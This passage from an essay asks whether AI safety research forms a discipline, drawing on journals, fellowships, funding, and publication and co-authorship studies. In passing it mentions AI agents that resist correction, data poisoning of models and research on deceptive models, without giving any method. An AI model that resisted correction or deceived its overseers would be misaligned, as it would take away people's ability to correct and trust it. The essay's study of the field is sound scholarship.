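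The six test projects would probably go to six different kinds of venue. The theorem on shutdown could go to a philosophy journal and the study of a model's internal features to a machine learning conference. Fairness researchers have a conference that would suit the hiring audit. The engineers who tested the car's vision might choose a computer vision conference, and the lawyer would want to publish in a law review. The biology trial might appear first as a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. Each venue would use referees from its own field, who would mostly judge the project by that field's standards.

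The Alignment Journal will not draw all of these papers away from other venues. Its authors can't publish the same work in another journal or at a conference. A doctoral student who needs a paper at a well-known machine learning conference would have to choose between the two, and a new journal with no published papers is a risky choice. Submissions must already be online as preprints, so people can read a paper before peer review is finished. The journal therefore mainly offers authors careful criticism and a credential that outsiders can recognise.

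Software can already do some of a referee's work. The Alignment Journal's editors describe a trial at the 2026 conference of AAAI, a long-established society for AI researchers, in which all 22,977 submissions received a clearly labelled review by an AI system. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures. The AI was especially good at finding technical errors but weak at judging whether a paper was new or important. A field most needs its own referees for those last two judgements, so a specialist community may remain necessary as the software improves.

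Mirror is an automated journal of interpretability in which language models carry out the research and write the papers. The Alignment Journal's editors told readers about it and asked whether anyone found it valuable. A journal becomes a journal of record when researchers think they have to read it, and earning that status takes longer than producing the papers.

### Meetings

AAAI gave alignment research its own track at its 2026 conference. Full papers were due by 1 August 2025, with a first round of rejections scheduled for September and final decisions for 8 November. The track puts alignment papers in front of other AI researchers at a very large conference, but AAAI controls the track and can change its rules or drop it.

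The same is true of the workshops at the big machine learning conferences. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, a personal list of events, includes two at ICML 2026, one on mechanistic interpretability and the other on how to align AI with people whose values differ. The second accepted position papers and unfinished work but had no formal proceedings. Workshops like these are good places to recruit, as Frickel and Gross would expect, because a student who came for the main conference can walk in out of curiosity.

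Some meetings, such as ODYSSEY, do belong to the field. ODYSSEY's organisers also help to run the Alignment Journal, and both projects have the same parent organisation. The journal's founders considered holding a conference instead, but thought that an annual deadline would slow publication and that an event would add a lot of work when their main aim was reviewing. They also wanted referees from neighbouring disciplines, who were unlikely to be among the authors submitting papers.

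There is also a broader society, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Stuart Russell, who called for an international association for AI safety in his 2024 talk, helped to found it. Its name covers both safety and ethics, whose communities used to meet separately. It is too early to tell whether the association could survive the departure of its founders.

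### Learning the work

Many newcomers enter AI safety through fellowships. MATS, one of the best known, pairs each fellow with an established researcher for a few months. AI companies also run fellowships. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes one that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI pays fellows a stipend, provides computing resources and mentors from its staff, and offers desks at Constellation, a non-profit research centre in Berkeley. Applicants need references but no particular academic qualification, and can come from computer science, social science, cybersecurity and several other fields.

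A programme like this can teach a capable person to run a project, but five months is short for an apprenticeship. A doctoral student has several years to learn what her teachers consider good evidence and to find out that some of those teachers are wrong. Fellowships also suit people who already have most of the skills they need, such as an engineer who can train a neural network but has never designed an experiment on deception.

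OpenAI expects each fellow to finish with a substantial piece of research, "such as a paper, benchmark, or dataset". But the Alignment Journal would not consider a benchmark, so a fellow could produce what her programme asked for and be unable to publish it there. Each policy may suit the institution that set it, but in a field with a settled route of training, teachers and editors would agree more about what a beginner should produce.

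Universities have started to offer longer training. SAINTS, a doctoral centre at the University of York, trains students from several disciplines to work on the safety of AI systems. Habli directs it, and York has a long tradition of safety engineering, so its students are likely to learn to ask how much risk is acceptable and who should decide. Someone who entered the field through a fellowship on deceptive models might have read almost none of the same papers. Both could become good researchers, but they might not be able to teach each other's introductory courses.

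Some of the field's own members think it puts too much effort into recruiting. *Now what*, a post on LessWrong, describes the "classic EA [effective altruism] pyramid scheme argument" that anyone who brings two people like herself into the field has doubled her impact. The post accepts that more researchers would be good, but points out that if everybody recruited, nobody would do the research. Academic disciplines mostly avoid this problem because they usually expect the people who teach students to do research as well.

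### Who employs AI safety researchers

Geoffrey Irving, an adviser to the Alignment Journal, has worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the journal, he is now chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit that uses automation in alignment research. He has had a long career in or near AI safety, and none of these employers is a university. Daniel Murfet, a senior editor at the journal, had the equivalent of tenure in mathematics at the University of Melbourne and now heads research at Timaeus, a non-profit. Ben-David and Collins thought a new science needed careers, and AI safety has them. Abbott's test is stricter, because it requires university departments to hire each other's graduates.

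Many of the journal's editors and advisers hold university posts, but in other subjects. Andrew Saxe is a professor of theoretical neuroscience and machine learning at University College London, Benjamin Van Roy is a professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, and Vince Conitzer is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 for his work in arithmetic geometry, is a professor of mathematics at Toronto and also works on OpenAI's safety team. When one of them retires, the department will presumably look for someone else in its own subject. Experimental psychologists who held chairs of philosophy in Germany had the same problem.

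Fifteen editors and advisers are a small and unusual sample. Stephen McAleese made a wider estimate in 2025 by listing organisations that work on AI safety and estimating how many people each employed. His total was the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, some 600 of them in technical research. Most of the organisations were companies and non-profits. This method probably misses academics who study robustness or fairness in ordinary departments and don't call their work AI safety, so it can't give a reliable share of jobs outside universities. But it suggests that most people who do use the label don't work at universities.

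One reason AI safety researchers work for companies is that the companies have the systems they want to study. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that less than a decade ago a language model needed only a handful of specialised processors, which a university laboratory could afford. Companies now train the largest models, and outsiders usually see only what the company allows. OpenAI's fellows, for instance, get credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems. A researcher who wants to examine a model before its release therefore has a good reason to work for the company building it.

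Transformer also argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths. One of these is probably tenure, which lets a professor publish an unwelcome result and keep her job. Few companies or charities offer anything like it.

### A community and its beliefs

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied what keeps the AI safety community together. An epistemic culture is roughly how a community decides what it knows, including the habits and institutions that support those decisions. The researchers looked for this culture in four places: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

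One paper concludes that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority) have merged into one community. Its recruiting and research support each other. For example, a forecast that dangerous AI will arrive soon might persuade a student to change career, and she may later write research that persuades other students. The paper begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the community's forums, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading about how to make them safer. She notices only after this how much influence her community has on companies, universities, journalists and governments.

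In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes. Ahmed and colleagues say that its grants strengthened these communities and spread their ideas about AI. The exchange went bankrupt later that year and the fund dissolved, but the community continued. Wang, citing their account, says that the culture they describe drives much of today's research and policymaking.

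The description is useful, but it doesn't show that AI safety is unusual. Every discipline recruits students who then produce its research, and the geneticists who founded the Environmental Mutagen Society also gave public lectures and ran training courses. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, including AI ethics researchers, so they can't say whether moral convictions and claims to knowledge support each other as much in those communities. The way people came to hold a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true, since someone could learn about extinction risk from a student club and still have good arguments that the risk is real.

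Their account gives more cause for concern about how the community handles criticism. People who meet the arguments, their friends and their future employers in the same place may risk losing friends and job prospects if they change their minds. People who read the same introductory books may also argue about details more readily than about the assumptions they share, even if, as a member of the community can reply, its forums are full of disagreement and anyone may comment.

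The paper drew little response from the community on LessWrong. When somebody posted its opening there, one reader complained that it was hard to read and that they couldn't find its main point. The poster explained that someone else had written it. *Now what* comes closer to engaging with the paper's concerns, since it criticizes recruitment from inside the community.

### Patrons and employers

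The Alignment Journal depends on the sort of funding that Ahmed and colleagues describe. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for its first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added some money, and NTT Research, where Riedel is a senior research scientist, gives support in kind. The journal expects to become an independent non-profit. Until then, its legal sponsor is Principles of Intelligence, which also runs a fellowship.

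The eight senior editors, rather than the donors, have authority over scholarly decisions. An adviser without a personal stake can act as an ombudsman and hear complaints against editors. One of the organisers thought that the risk of bias outweighed the benefit of sponsorship by AI companies, but was willing to consider donations from individual employees. A donor can still affect the field's standards by deciding whether a journal for theoretical work exists.

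Companies have more direct influence over the people who work for them. At least four of the journal's fifteen editors and advisers work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers advice charity, notes that another adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Suppose a paper shows that a company's method of monitoring its models has a serious flaw. The best qualified referees may include the people who developed the method, and if they reviewed the paper, the journal would publish their names with it. Even an honest referee might worry about what her manager would think of a favourable report.

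80,000 Hours also wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI had just fired three staff who were trying to keep its models monitorable, and in November it complained of "fresh clauses gagging staff" at AI companies. Its account should be read with caution, because it campaigns for more people to work on AI risk and had called the firings dubious, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for them. But if researchers think they could be fired for such work, that is enough to affect what they write.

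The journal's founders expect that staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and the American national laboratories, and some foreign students, won't be allowed to accept payment for reviewing. These reviewers can give the fee to a charity, but the founders admit this is a weaker incentive. If payment is what gets reviews done on time, company staff and independent researchers may end up doing more of the reviewing than government scientists.

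Other fields share this problem. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue in which Ahmed's paper appeared. They argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limits what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Medical researchers also take money from drug companies, and their journals have long had rules on disclosing it. A field that depends on industry can keep its standards if its members agree on them and can enforce them.

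Patrons of AI safety seem to want different things. OpenAI prefers applicants whose work is "empirically grounded and technically strong", while the Alignment Journal wants claims that would matter even if every current model disappeared. A newcomer therefore has reason to build an evaluation to get a fellowship at OpenAI, but to prove a theorem to get an article into the journal. In Whitley's terms, dependence and uncertainty are both high. There is no single group of colleagues whose opinion a newcomer needs most.

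### Verdicts on the five criteria

Two of the five verdicts are fairly easy. AI safety has no journal of record, because the Alignment Journal had published nothing when it opened and will cover only part of the field. It also has no academic job market in Abbott's sense, because even the field's best-known professors hold posts in other subjects.

The other three are closer calls. The field has regular meetings, but the largest belong to other disciplines, and its own are new. A student can get a doctorate at York, but there is no sign yet that AI safety researchers elsewhere would expect a beginner to know what York teaches. Whether researchers control their own field is the most doubtful. They edit its new journal and mentor its fellows, so outsiders don't have full control. But the money comes largely from a few donors and companies, and the collapse of the FTX Future Fund showed how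 quickly such funding can disappear.

AI safety most resembles genetic toxicology in these results, but its researchers rely less on legal requirements and much more on voluntary funding.

| Criterion | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Journal of record | Not met | Researchers from several parts of the field come to rely on one journal |
| Regular meeting or society | Partly met | A meeting of the field's own outlasts its founders, and its members choose the speakers |
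| Route of training | Partly met | Several universities teach a similar core and recognise each other's degrees |
| Academic job market | Not met | Departments advertise posts in AI safety and hire each other's graduates |
| Control over review and funding | Partly met | Researchers in the field referee grants from many independent sources |

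## What publication data show about who works with whom

AI safety researchers have no journal of record or academic job market, but they might still work together closely enough to form one community. An analyst can check this with publication records by linking people who have written a paper together and looking for groups with many links inside them and few between them. She can also link papers by citation, which shows who reads whom. Kuhn advised historians to identify a scientific community before asking what its members share, and these methods let an analyst do that for thousands of people at once.

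Analysts have to decide which papers are about AI safety before they can see who wrote them, and that requires a definition of the field. An analyst who includes only papers that mention extinction will find a small community worried about extinction, while one who includes everything on making AI reliable will find a large, scattered community. Neither result can show which definition is right, because each depends on the definition chosen beforehand.

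### Counting AI safety papers

Staff at the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies, found "no authoritative Journal of AI Safety to consult", so they wrote their own definition of AI safety research. It covers research on getting AI systems to do what they are meant to do in real use, "with minimal adverse side effects".

The definition is deliberately broad, covering robustness, explainability, alignment and unwanted bias. ETO assumes, for example, that people who design credit-scoring systems don't intend them to discriminate illegally, so it counts discrimination as a failure of the system. A paper qualifies only if its main subject fits the definition, so adding a short statement about social impact isn't enough. ETO usually leaves out arguments about what fairness is, and is less likely to count research on public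 policy. It would therefore include the hiring audit and the test of the car's vision, but probably not the licensing proposal.

ETO's *Documentation* describes how the staff turned this definition into a count.

1. They gathered articles that might be about AI safety, including some from relevant conferences and workshops, and labelled 2,806 of them after reading the titles and abstracts.
2. Other researchers labelled 256 of the same articles independently. The two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time.
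3. The staff wrote 83 rough rules, most of them matches on words, phrases or dates, and used these to label more articles automatically.
4. They trained a classifier on the automatic labels and compared its verdicts with the human ones. Of the articles it flagged, 73.1% were ones that people had labelled as AI safety. It found 79.8% of all the articles with that label.
5. They ran the classifier on the English-language AI articles in a very large database of scholarly work.

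People applying the same written definition to the same articles still disagreed about one in four of them. If there were 100 true AI safety articles, the classifier would find about 80 and wrongly add about 29. The total of 109 would be nearly right as a count, but more than a quarter of the articles on the list wouldn't belong there, which would be a serious problem for studying who works with whom. The classifier may also perform worse on AI research as a whole, because the test articles probably included an unusually high share of safety work.

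ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew by 312% over that period, but safety was still only about 2% of AI research, which was also growing. ETO's newer figures, on its *AI safety* page, cover 2019 to 2024. American authors contributed to 11,829 of those articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 altogether. American output grew by 66%, Chinese output by 365% and Indian output by 1,481%.

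The two sets of figures aren't comparable. In the older set, 30% of the articles, about 13,500, had American authors. The number is lower in the newer set, even though the two periods share five of their six years and American output was rising. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improvements to the data on authors' affiliations, which probably explain much of the difference.

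A narrower definition of AI safety produces very different results. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes a project that used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three big machine learning conferences since 2019. The project classified fairness, truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI separately from safety, which left 2,328 safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and most of the increase came after ETO's older figures end.

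The post also reports that five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a connection with a known AI safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. The count misses some connections, but it suggests that most people now writing safety papers for these conferences are outside the network of non-profits, fellowships and donors that Ahmed and colleagues wrote about.

### The range of topics

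Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used publication data to challenge the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, up to 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "train". The search returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the combined set after reading them.

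Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, as when a classifier learns badly because some of its training examples have the wrong labels. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that resist correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. They also mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and attacks on models. They concluded that AI safety continues the older work of making technology reliable, and that the field should welcome people with many different motives.

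The review is good evidence that many people try to make AI safer without mentioning extinction, but it's weaker evidence about how common each concern is. Statisticians call a method "robust" if it copes with noise and outliers, so a search for the word was likely to find many papers on that. The databases also leave out most preprints and everything on web forums, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, and people worried about existential risk do much of their writing there. The search is also old. About nine-tenths of the safety papers in the LessWrong count date from 2024 or later.

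The review can't show that a shared aim unites the field, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh selected only papers whose stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI. The variety of topics among the 383 papers is more informative, since the selection rules didn't require it.

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an older study by Kirchner and colleagues, covers some of what the review leaves out. They used software to group preprints and Alignment Forum posts by their wording, and reported a fast-growing field with several subfields developing in parallel. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly in preprints, so a review of journals and conferences would have missed much of the theory.

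The researchers chose to sort the texts into five clusters. The software would have produced five however similar the texts were, so the result doesn't show that the field had five natural parts. The clusters are still a useful guide to what alignment researchers were writing about before ChatGPT came out.

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds a different division among 497 alignment papers, classing 206 as technical and 291 as sociotechnical. Its annotators also recorded what AI was meant to be aligned with in each paper, and marked 69 as having no clear target. If alignment is a relation between a system's goals and somebody else's, those 69 papers don't clearly specify the other party's goals.

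### Safety authors and ethics authors

The largest study of collaboration, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), examines whether AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers write papers together. It began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Some of these conferences covered machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialised in ethics, fairness or security.

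The search used 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". In a test, the keywords had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so a language model screened each title and abstract and removed papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

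A paper that matches only safety keywords counts as "pure safety", one that matches only ethics keywords counts as "pure ethics", and the rest are "mixed". The two pure groups have 2,874 and 2,959 papers, and only 609 papers are mixed. An author's label comes from the keywords in all of that author's papers.

Roytburg and Miller then found that, among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set, 83.1% of collaborations were within one group and 16.9% were between the groups. Whether 16.9% is low depends on how often collaborations would cross groups if people chose their co-authors at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of authors work on safety and 40% on ethics. A random pair has a 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% chance of being a safety author followed by an ethics author, and the same chance of being the reverse, so 48% of pairs would cross groups. In that case, the observed 16.9%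 would mean that authors collaborate across groups much less often than they would by chance.

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations are within either safety or ethics. Of the collaborations involving a safety author, 73.5% are with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. These percentages imply that for every 100 collaborations between the two fields, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, which gives the overall figure of 491 out of 591. If the same people had the same number of collaborations but chose their partners at random, about 49% of collaborations would be between the two fields, rather than 16.9%.

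This arithmetic works only if there are just two groups, but by Roytburg and Miller's own count, 51% of these authors are mixed. They seem to have assigned each mixed author to one side, and they would have had to, because two coauthors can't be a pure safety author and a pure ethics author when the paper they share counts towards both their labels. Every collaboration between the two sides must therefore involve somebody who has done some of each.

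For the same reason, the method makes co-authors look alike. Suppose Anna and Ben have each published two papers, one of them together. The shared paper is half of each person's record, so they will tend to get the same label even if their other papers have nothing in common. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with versions in which they had shuffled the labels at random, and the real one was clearly more divided. But shuffling also breaks the connection between people's labels and their papers, so it can't show how much of the division comes from the method. A fairer test would ignore each pair's shared papers when labelling them.

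The keywords also reflect assumptions about what the two fields are. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list, so a lawyer who proposes licences because she fears extinction could count as an ethics author. "Interpretability" and "explainability" are on the safety list, while plain "transparency" is on the ethics list. Roytburg and Miller had a specialist in each field review the lists, and they accept that dividing the topics differently could change the numbers.

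There is probably still a real division between the two communities. They began separately and have had different conferences for years, and fewer than a tenth of the papers use both vocabularies. But half of the regular authors have used both at some point, so the 83.1% figure probably overstates how sharp the division is.

### The people in between

To find how many people connect the two groups, Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between any safety author and any ethics author. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. (The paper's abstract gives the 5% result for papers, but both figures are for authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile and depends on a few people who link them.

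This result is less dramatic when compared with randomly shuffled labels, where the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%. A few people have far more co-authors than everyone else, so they connect almost any two groups, even groups chosen at random. The actual figures are only a few percentage points higher than the random ones, though the difference is more than chance would explain. If those 46 people retired, safety researchers would also lose many of their connections with each other.

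Another of their results is harder to reconcile with two tight communities. They counted how many pairs of authors a chain of at most five links could connect. The share was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors, 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, and 16.9% for pairs with one of each (a different measure from the 16.9% above). With shuffled labels, the share for mixed pairs would have been 21.5%. An ethics author is therefore slightly more likely to be connected within five links to a safety author than to another ethics author. AI ethics may itself be several communities, which wouldn't be surprising for a field that includes work on privacy, copyright and criminal justice.

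Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social than intellectual, and, like Harding and Kirk-Giannini, they want the two fields to share venues. Their data record who co-writes conference papers, so they can't show why people stay apart. A safety researcher may have no co-authors who work on fairness because she has never met any, or because she has read their papers and found nothing she could use.

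### Collaborators and subjects

Carefully labelled publication data can settle whether AI safety researchers form one community or several. The evidence so far points to several. Much of the recent growth at machine learning conferences comes from people with no known link to the dedicated safety organisations. The theorists on the forum published in different places from the experimenters, and safety and ethics authors seem to work together less than chance would predict.

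The same data can't settle whether AI safety has one subject, because people can collaborate without studying the same thing. The trial of chatbots and laboratory biology might need a biologist, a statistician and somebody who knows how to test language models. An analyst would rightly link them as co-authors, but the biologist would go back to studying viruses. Researchers can also share a subject without writing papers together. A map of co-authorships from 1900 would probably have shown little contact between geneticists and cytologists, although both were interested in heredity.

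Citations are a somewhat better guide to subject matter, since researchers tend to cite other work on their own problem. ETO's map of all the sciences groups articles by their citations without using any definition of AI safety, which avoids part of the circularity. *The state of global AI safety research*, an earlier ETO analysis, lists notable clusters of AI safety articles on this map. They dealt with data poisoning (corrupting a model's training examples), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and detecting inputs unlike those a model was trained on. So what ETO calls AI safety looks like several bodies of literature, partly because ETO's definition is so broad. A definition that left out fairness and bias would include fewer.

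Separate literatures could still turn out to have one subject in Shapere's sense, if a single theory explained what they are about. A citation map from 1819 would probably have placed electricity and magnetism apart, accurately reflecting what physicists were reading. The following year, Ørsted found that an electric current moves a compass needle, which showed that the two were connected.

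## Whether a research field needs a shared subject

Nobody can count on a discovery like Ørsted's to unite the literatures of AI safety. How much that matters depends on what a shared subject does for researchers. It might give them standards for judging each other's work, knowledge that outlasts a particular problem, or results that build on one another. If they can get these another way, they don't need a shared subject. Some critics also think turning a field into a discipline does harm, especially when its members want to prevent a danger.

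### Who can judge the work

One argument for a shared subject is about referees.

1. Research that goes on for decades needs people who can tell good work from bad.
2. They can't do this consistently without common standards.
3. They get common standards from studying a common subject.
4. So research that goes on for decades needs a common subject.

People can get standards from a common method as well as from a common subject. Suppose the biology trial has 150 people in each group, and 12 with a chatbot and 6 without one complete the procedures. A statistician who knows nothing about viruses or language models can work out that the difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 9. Using the same standards she would apply to a trial of fertilisers, she will tell the experimenters that the chatbot may have helped a lot or not at all.

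But she can't say whether the harmless procedures are good stand-ins for making a pathogen, or whether a 9-point difference ought to worry anyone. An editor can ask a virologist and a security expert those questions. He then has to decide, for instance, whether a rigorous trial of the wrong procedure is worth more than a rough trial of the right one, and none of his referees has learned to make that comparison. Editors of general medical journals routinely make similar comparisons because they had much the same medical training and have a fairly definite idea of what helps a patient.

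A shared method can replace a shared subject for some purposes, but AI safety researchers don't have a common method. Their work includes theorems, trials and draft laws, which can't all be judged by the same test of quality.

The argument may also have the order wrong. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that the boundaries of a discipline affect how its members set norms for evaluating research. If so, people who referee each other's papers for long enough might develop common standards without starting from a common subject. Judges, for example, hear cases on subjects as different as drainage and divorce, and they stay roughly consistent by publishing their reasons and reading each other's. The comparison is imperfect, though, because judges all studied law first.

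### Knowledge that outlasts a problem

Abbott's argument in "The Context of Disciplines", a chapter of *Chaos of Disciplines*, is about whether a community organised around a problem can last.

1. There are far more research problems than disciplines, so a university can't have a department for each problem.
2. Problems have a life cycle, since people eventually solve them or lose interest.
3. Knowledge tied to one problem is of little use for the next, whereas a discipline's knowledge can travel between problems.
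4. So communities organised around problems seldom last, and they depend on disciplines for much of what they know.

According to *New book — In Defense of Disciplines, by Jerry A. Jacobs* (Work in Progress, 2014), the major American research universities have far more interdisciplinary centres, institutes and programmes than discipline-based departments. This roughly fits Abbott's view. He expects both kinds of organisation to persist, with the centres forming around problems and the departments staying much the same.

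Random assignment is one counterexample to Abbott's claim that problem-based knowledge doesn't transfer to other problems. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher worked at an agricultural research station, where people wanted to know which fertilisers raised crop yields. He recommended assigning treatments to plots of land at random. By the late 1940s doctors were assigning tuberculosis patients to treatments in the same way. The method could transfer because Fisher had stated it in terms that didn't depend on crops, and it became part of statistics. Abbott could reply that work on practical problems sometimes produces transferable knowledge, but that a discipline ends up maintaining it. The Alignment Journal's rule that a claim must survive the deletion of any particular model looks like an attempt to get such knowledge directly.

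AI safety is also broader than most of the problems Abbott had in mind, and people may need it for as long as they build AI systems. He allowed an exception for fields with steady outside clients, giving criminology as his example. Police forces, courts and prisons want advice and trained staff, whatever is fashionable in universities.

Criminology is a useful test because sociologists have disputed whether it is a discipline. In April 2000, Karen Heimer, Robert Sampson and Joachim Savelsberg wrote a memo arguing that it couldn't be a distinct discipline because it "does not have an intellectual core". *Where is Criminology?* reports that they pointed to other specialties within sociology that had journals without claiming to be disciplines. They also complained that criminology departments aimed to hire people with doctorates in criminology or criminal justice. But departments that hire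 each other's graduates are what Abbott looks for in a discipline. If the memo is right, criminology was acquiring a discipline's job market without an intellectual core. Work in Progress describes similar hiring in social work and education.

A practical problem can support a discipline if enough employers continue to face it. AI safety depends on a few donors and companies, which could lose interest much sooner than courts will stop dealing with crime.

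### Results that add up

The argument from accumulation is about progress rather than survival.

1. A field makes progress only if its results accumulate.
2. Results accumulate only if they bear on the same things.
3. AI safety researchers study different things.
4. So AI safety as a whole can't make progress, although parts of it can.

Results accumulate most simply when studies measure the same thing, as two audits of the same hiring model do. Suppose one team finds that the model scores white applicants 6 points higher on average than equally qualified black applicants, and another finds a gap of 2 points. If each estimate has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 3 points, their average is 4 points with a standard error of 3/√2, or about 2.1, which makes it more precise than either estimate alone. A hiring audit can't be averaged in this way with a test of road-sign recognition,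 because the two measure different things.

But results about different things can also accumulate by bearing on the same decision. Suppose a car's vision system misreads one stop sign in 10,000, and the car's stored map fails to correct one misreading in 100. If the failures are independent, the car misses one stop sign in a million. An engineer needs both the vision result and the map result to decide whether the car is safe enough. Somebody still has to check how the results fit together, because the failures might not be independent. For example, roadworks might hide a sign in the same place where the map is out of date.

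Results collected for one decision may not be much use for another. When a company replaces its vision system, for example, its engineers have to measure the error rate again, whereas anyone can still use a fact about how fog scatters light.

AI safety researchers could also accumulate knowledge about harms. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond proposed this in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, after a workshop in January 2023. They wanted the community to identify the types of harm AI causes, work out which systems tend to cause each type, measure and remedy the harms, and finally prevent new ones. Researchers would learn from safety workers in older fields and from public records such as the AI Incident Database. They would measure a harm by both its severity and the number of people affected. If an app makes one user unhappy about her body, the harm is small, but the total may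 be very large if the app reaches millions of people every day.

Einarsson and colleagues divide the harms by victim. They trace harm to individuals mostly to mistakes in development, and harm to groups mostly to biased data. Harm to individuals includes an incident in which a robot punctured a can of bear spray and sent people to hospital. Harm to society more often comes from systems that work correctly but have unforeseen effects once millions of people use them. If they are right about these causes, a single catalogue could hold all three types of harm, but a remedy for one type might do nothing for the others. They also accept that a framework based on known mistakes wouldn't stop developers from building systems that are harmful in new ways. People would still need explanations to deal with dangers nobody has recorded.

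### Popper on problems

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper wrote, "We are not students of some subject matter but students of problems." He thought dividing knowledge into disciplines was comparatively unimportant. One could argue from this that a field doesn't need a shared subject.

1. Researchers try to solve problems, and one problem may require theories from many disciplines.
2. Disciplines are separate partly for historical reasons, and partly because universities find it convenient to organise teaching and appointments that way.
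3. So kinds of things don't distinguish disciplines, and researchers don't need to have one in common.

Popper's first example is a geologist who needs mathematics, physics and chemistry to find out whether a district contains oil or uranium. His second is an atomic physicist who may need a geological survey to test a prediction about which atoms are stable, presumably because the survey shows how common different elements are.

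The conclusion goes further than these examples support. Popper admits that looking for oil still belongs to geology in some sense, since a problem belongs to the discipline whose theories gave rise to it. He also thinks that theories tend to grow into unified systems, because a theory is more satisfactory if several independent kinds of evidence support it, and only a wide-ranging theory can have such support. So he doesn't require researchers to share a subject, but he still expects a discipline to have a loose cluster of theories. AI safety has no such cluster. The theorem on shutdown comes from decision theory, and the hiring audit from research on discrimination.

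Popper was also writing mainly about problems of explanation, whereas the problems that unite AI safety researchers are practical. Jacobs describes a similar point that the psychologists Muzafer and Carolyn Sherif made about the social sciences in 1969, that people's problems don't divide neatly along disciplinary lines. But the Sherifs didn't think the aim of interdisciplinary research was to solve particular practical problems, such as where to send police to reduce crime. The distinction matters because someone can solve a practical problem without learning anything that helps with the next one.

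### Fields built on a purpose

William Clark defended fields with practical aims in a 2007 editorial introducing the sustainability science section of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Sustainability scientists want people to meet their needs without destroying the natural systems they depend on. Clark wrote that the field, like agricultural science and health science, is "defined by the problems it addresses rather than by the disciplines it employs".

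1. Agricultural science and health science are successful fields whose members use many disciplines.
2. Their problems, and not a shared subject, are what hold them together.
3. Sustainability science is a field of the same kind, and already has a research agenda, results and university teaching.
4. So a field can do well without a shared subject.

Clark doesn't quite say that a problem is enough to hold a field together, because he also gives sustainability science a definite subject. Although he denied that the field relied on one discipline, he said its scientists concentrate on how human and environmental systems affect each other. In a fishery, for example, heavier fishing leaves fewer fish to breed, scarcity raises the price, and the higher price may attract more boats. A biologist who studied only the fish or an economist who studied only the market would miss this.

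AI safety researchers could try the same approach and study how people and AI systems affect each other. That subject would include the hiring audit and the biology trial, but also research on whether chatbots help children learn French, so the researchers would still need their purpose to narrow the field. Even then, the study of a model's internal features would hardly fit.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) that design is worth studying in its own right.

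1. Natural scientists find out how things are, while designers work out how to change things to serve a purpose.
2. Some knowledge about design applies to anything people design, such as how to compare alternatives, or how to search when there are too many to examine.
3. So people who design very different things can belong to one discipline.

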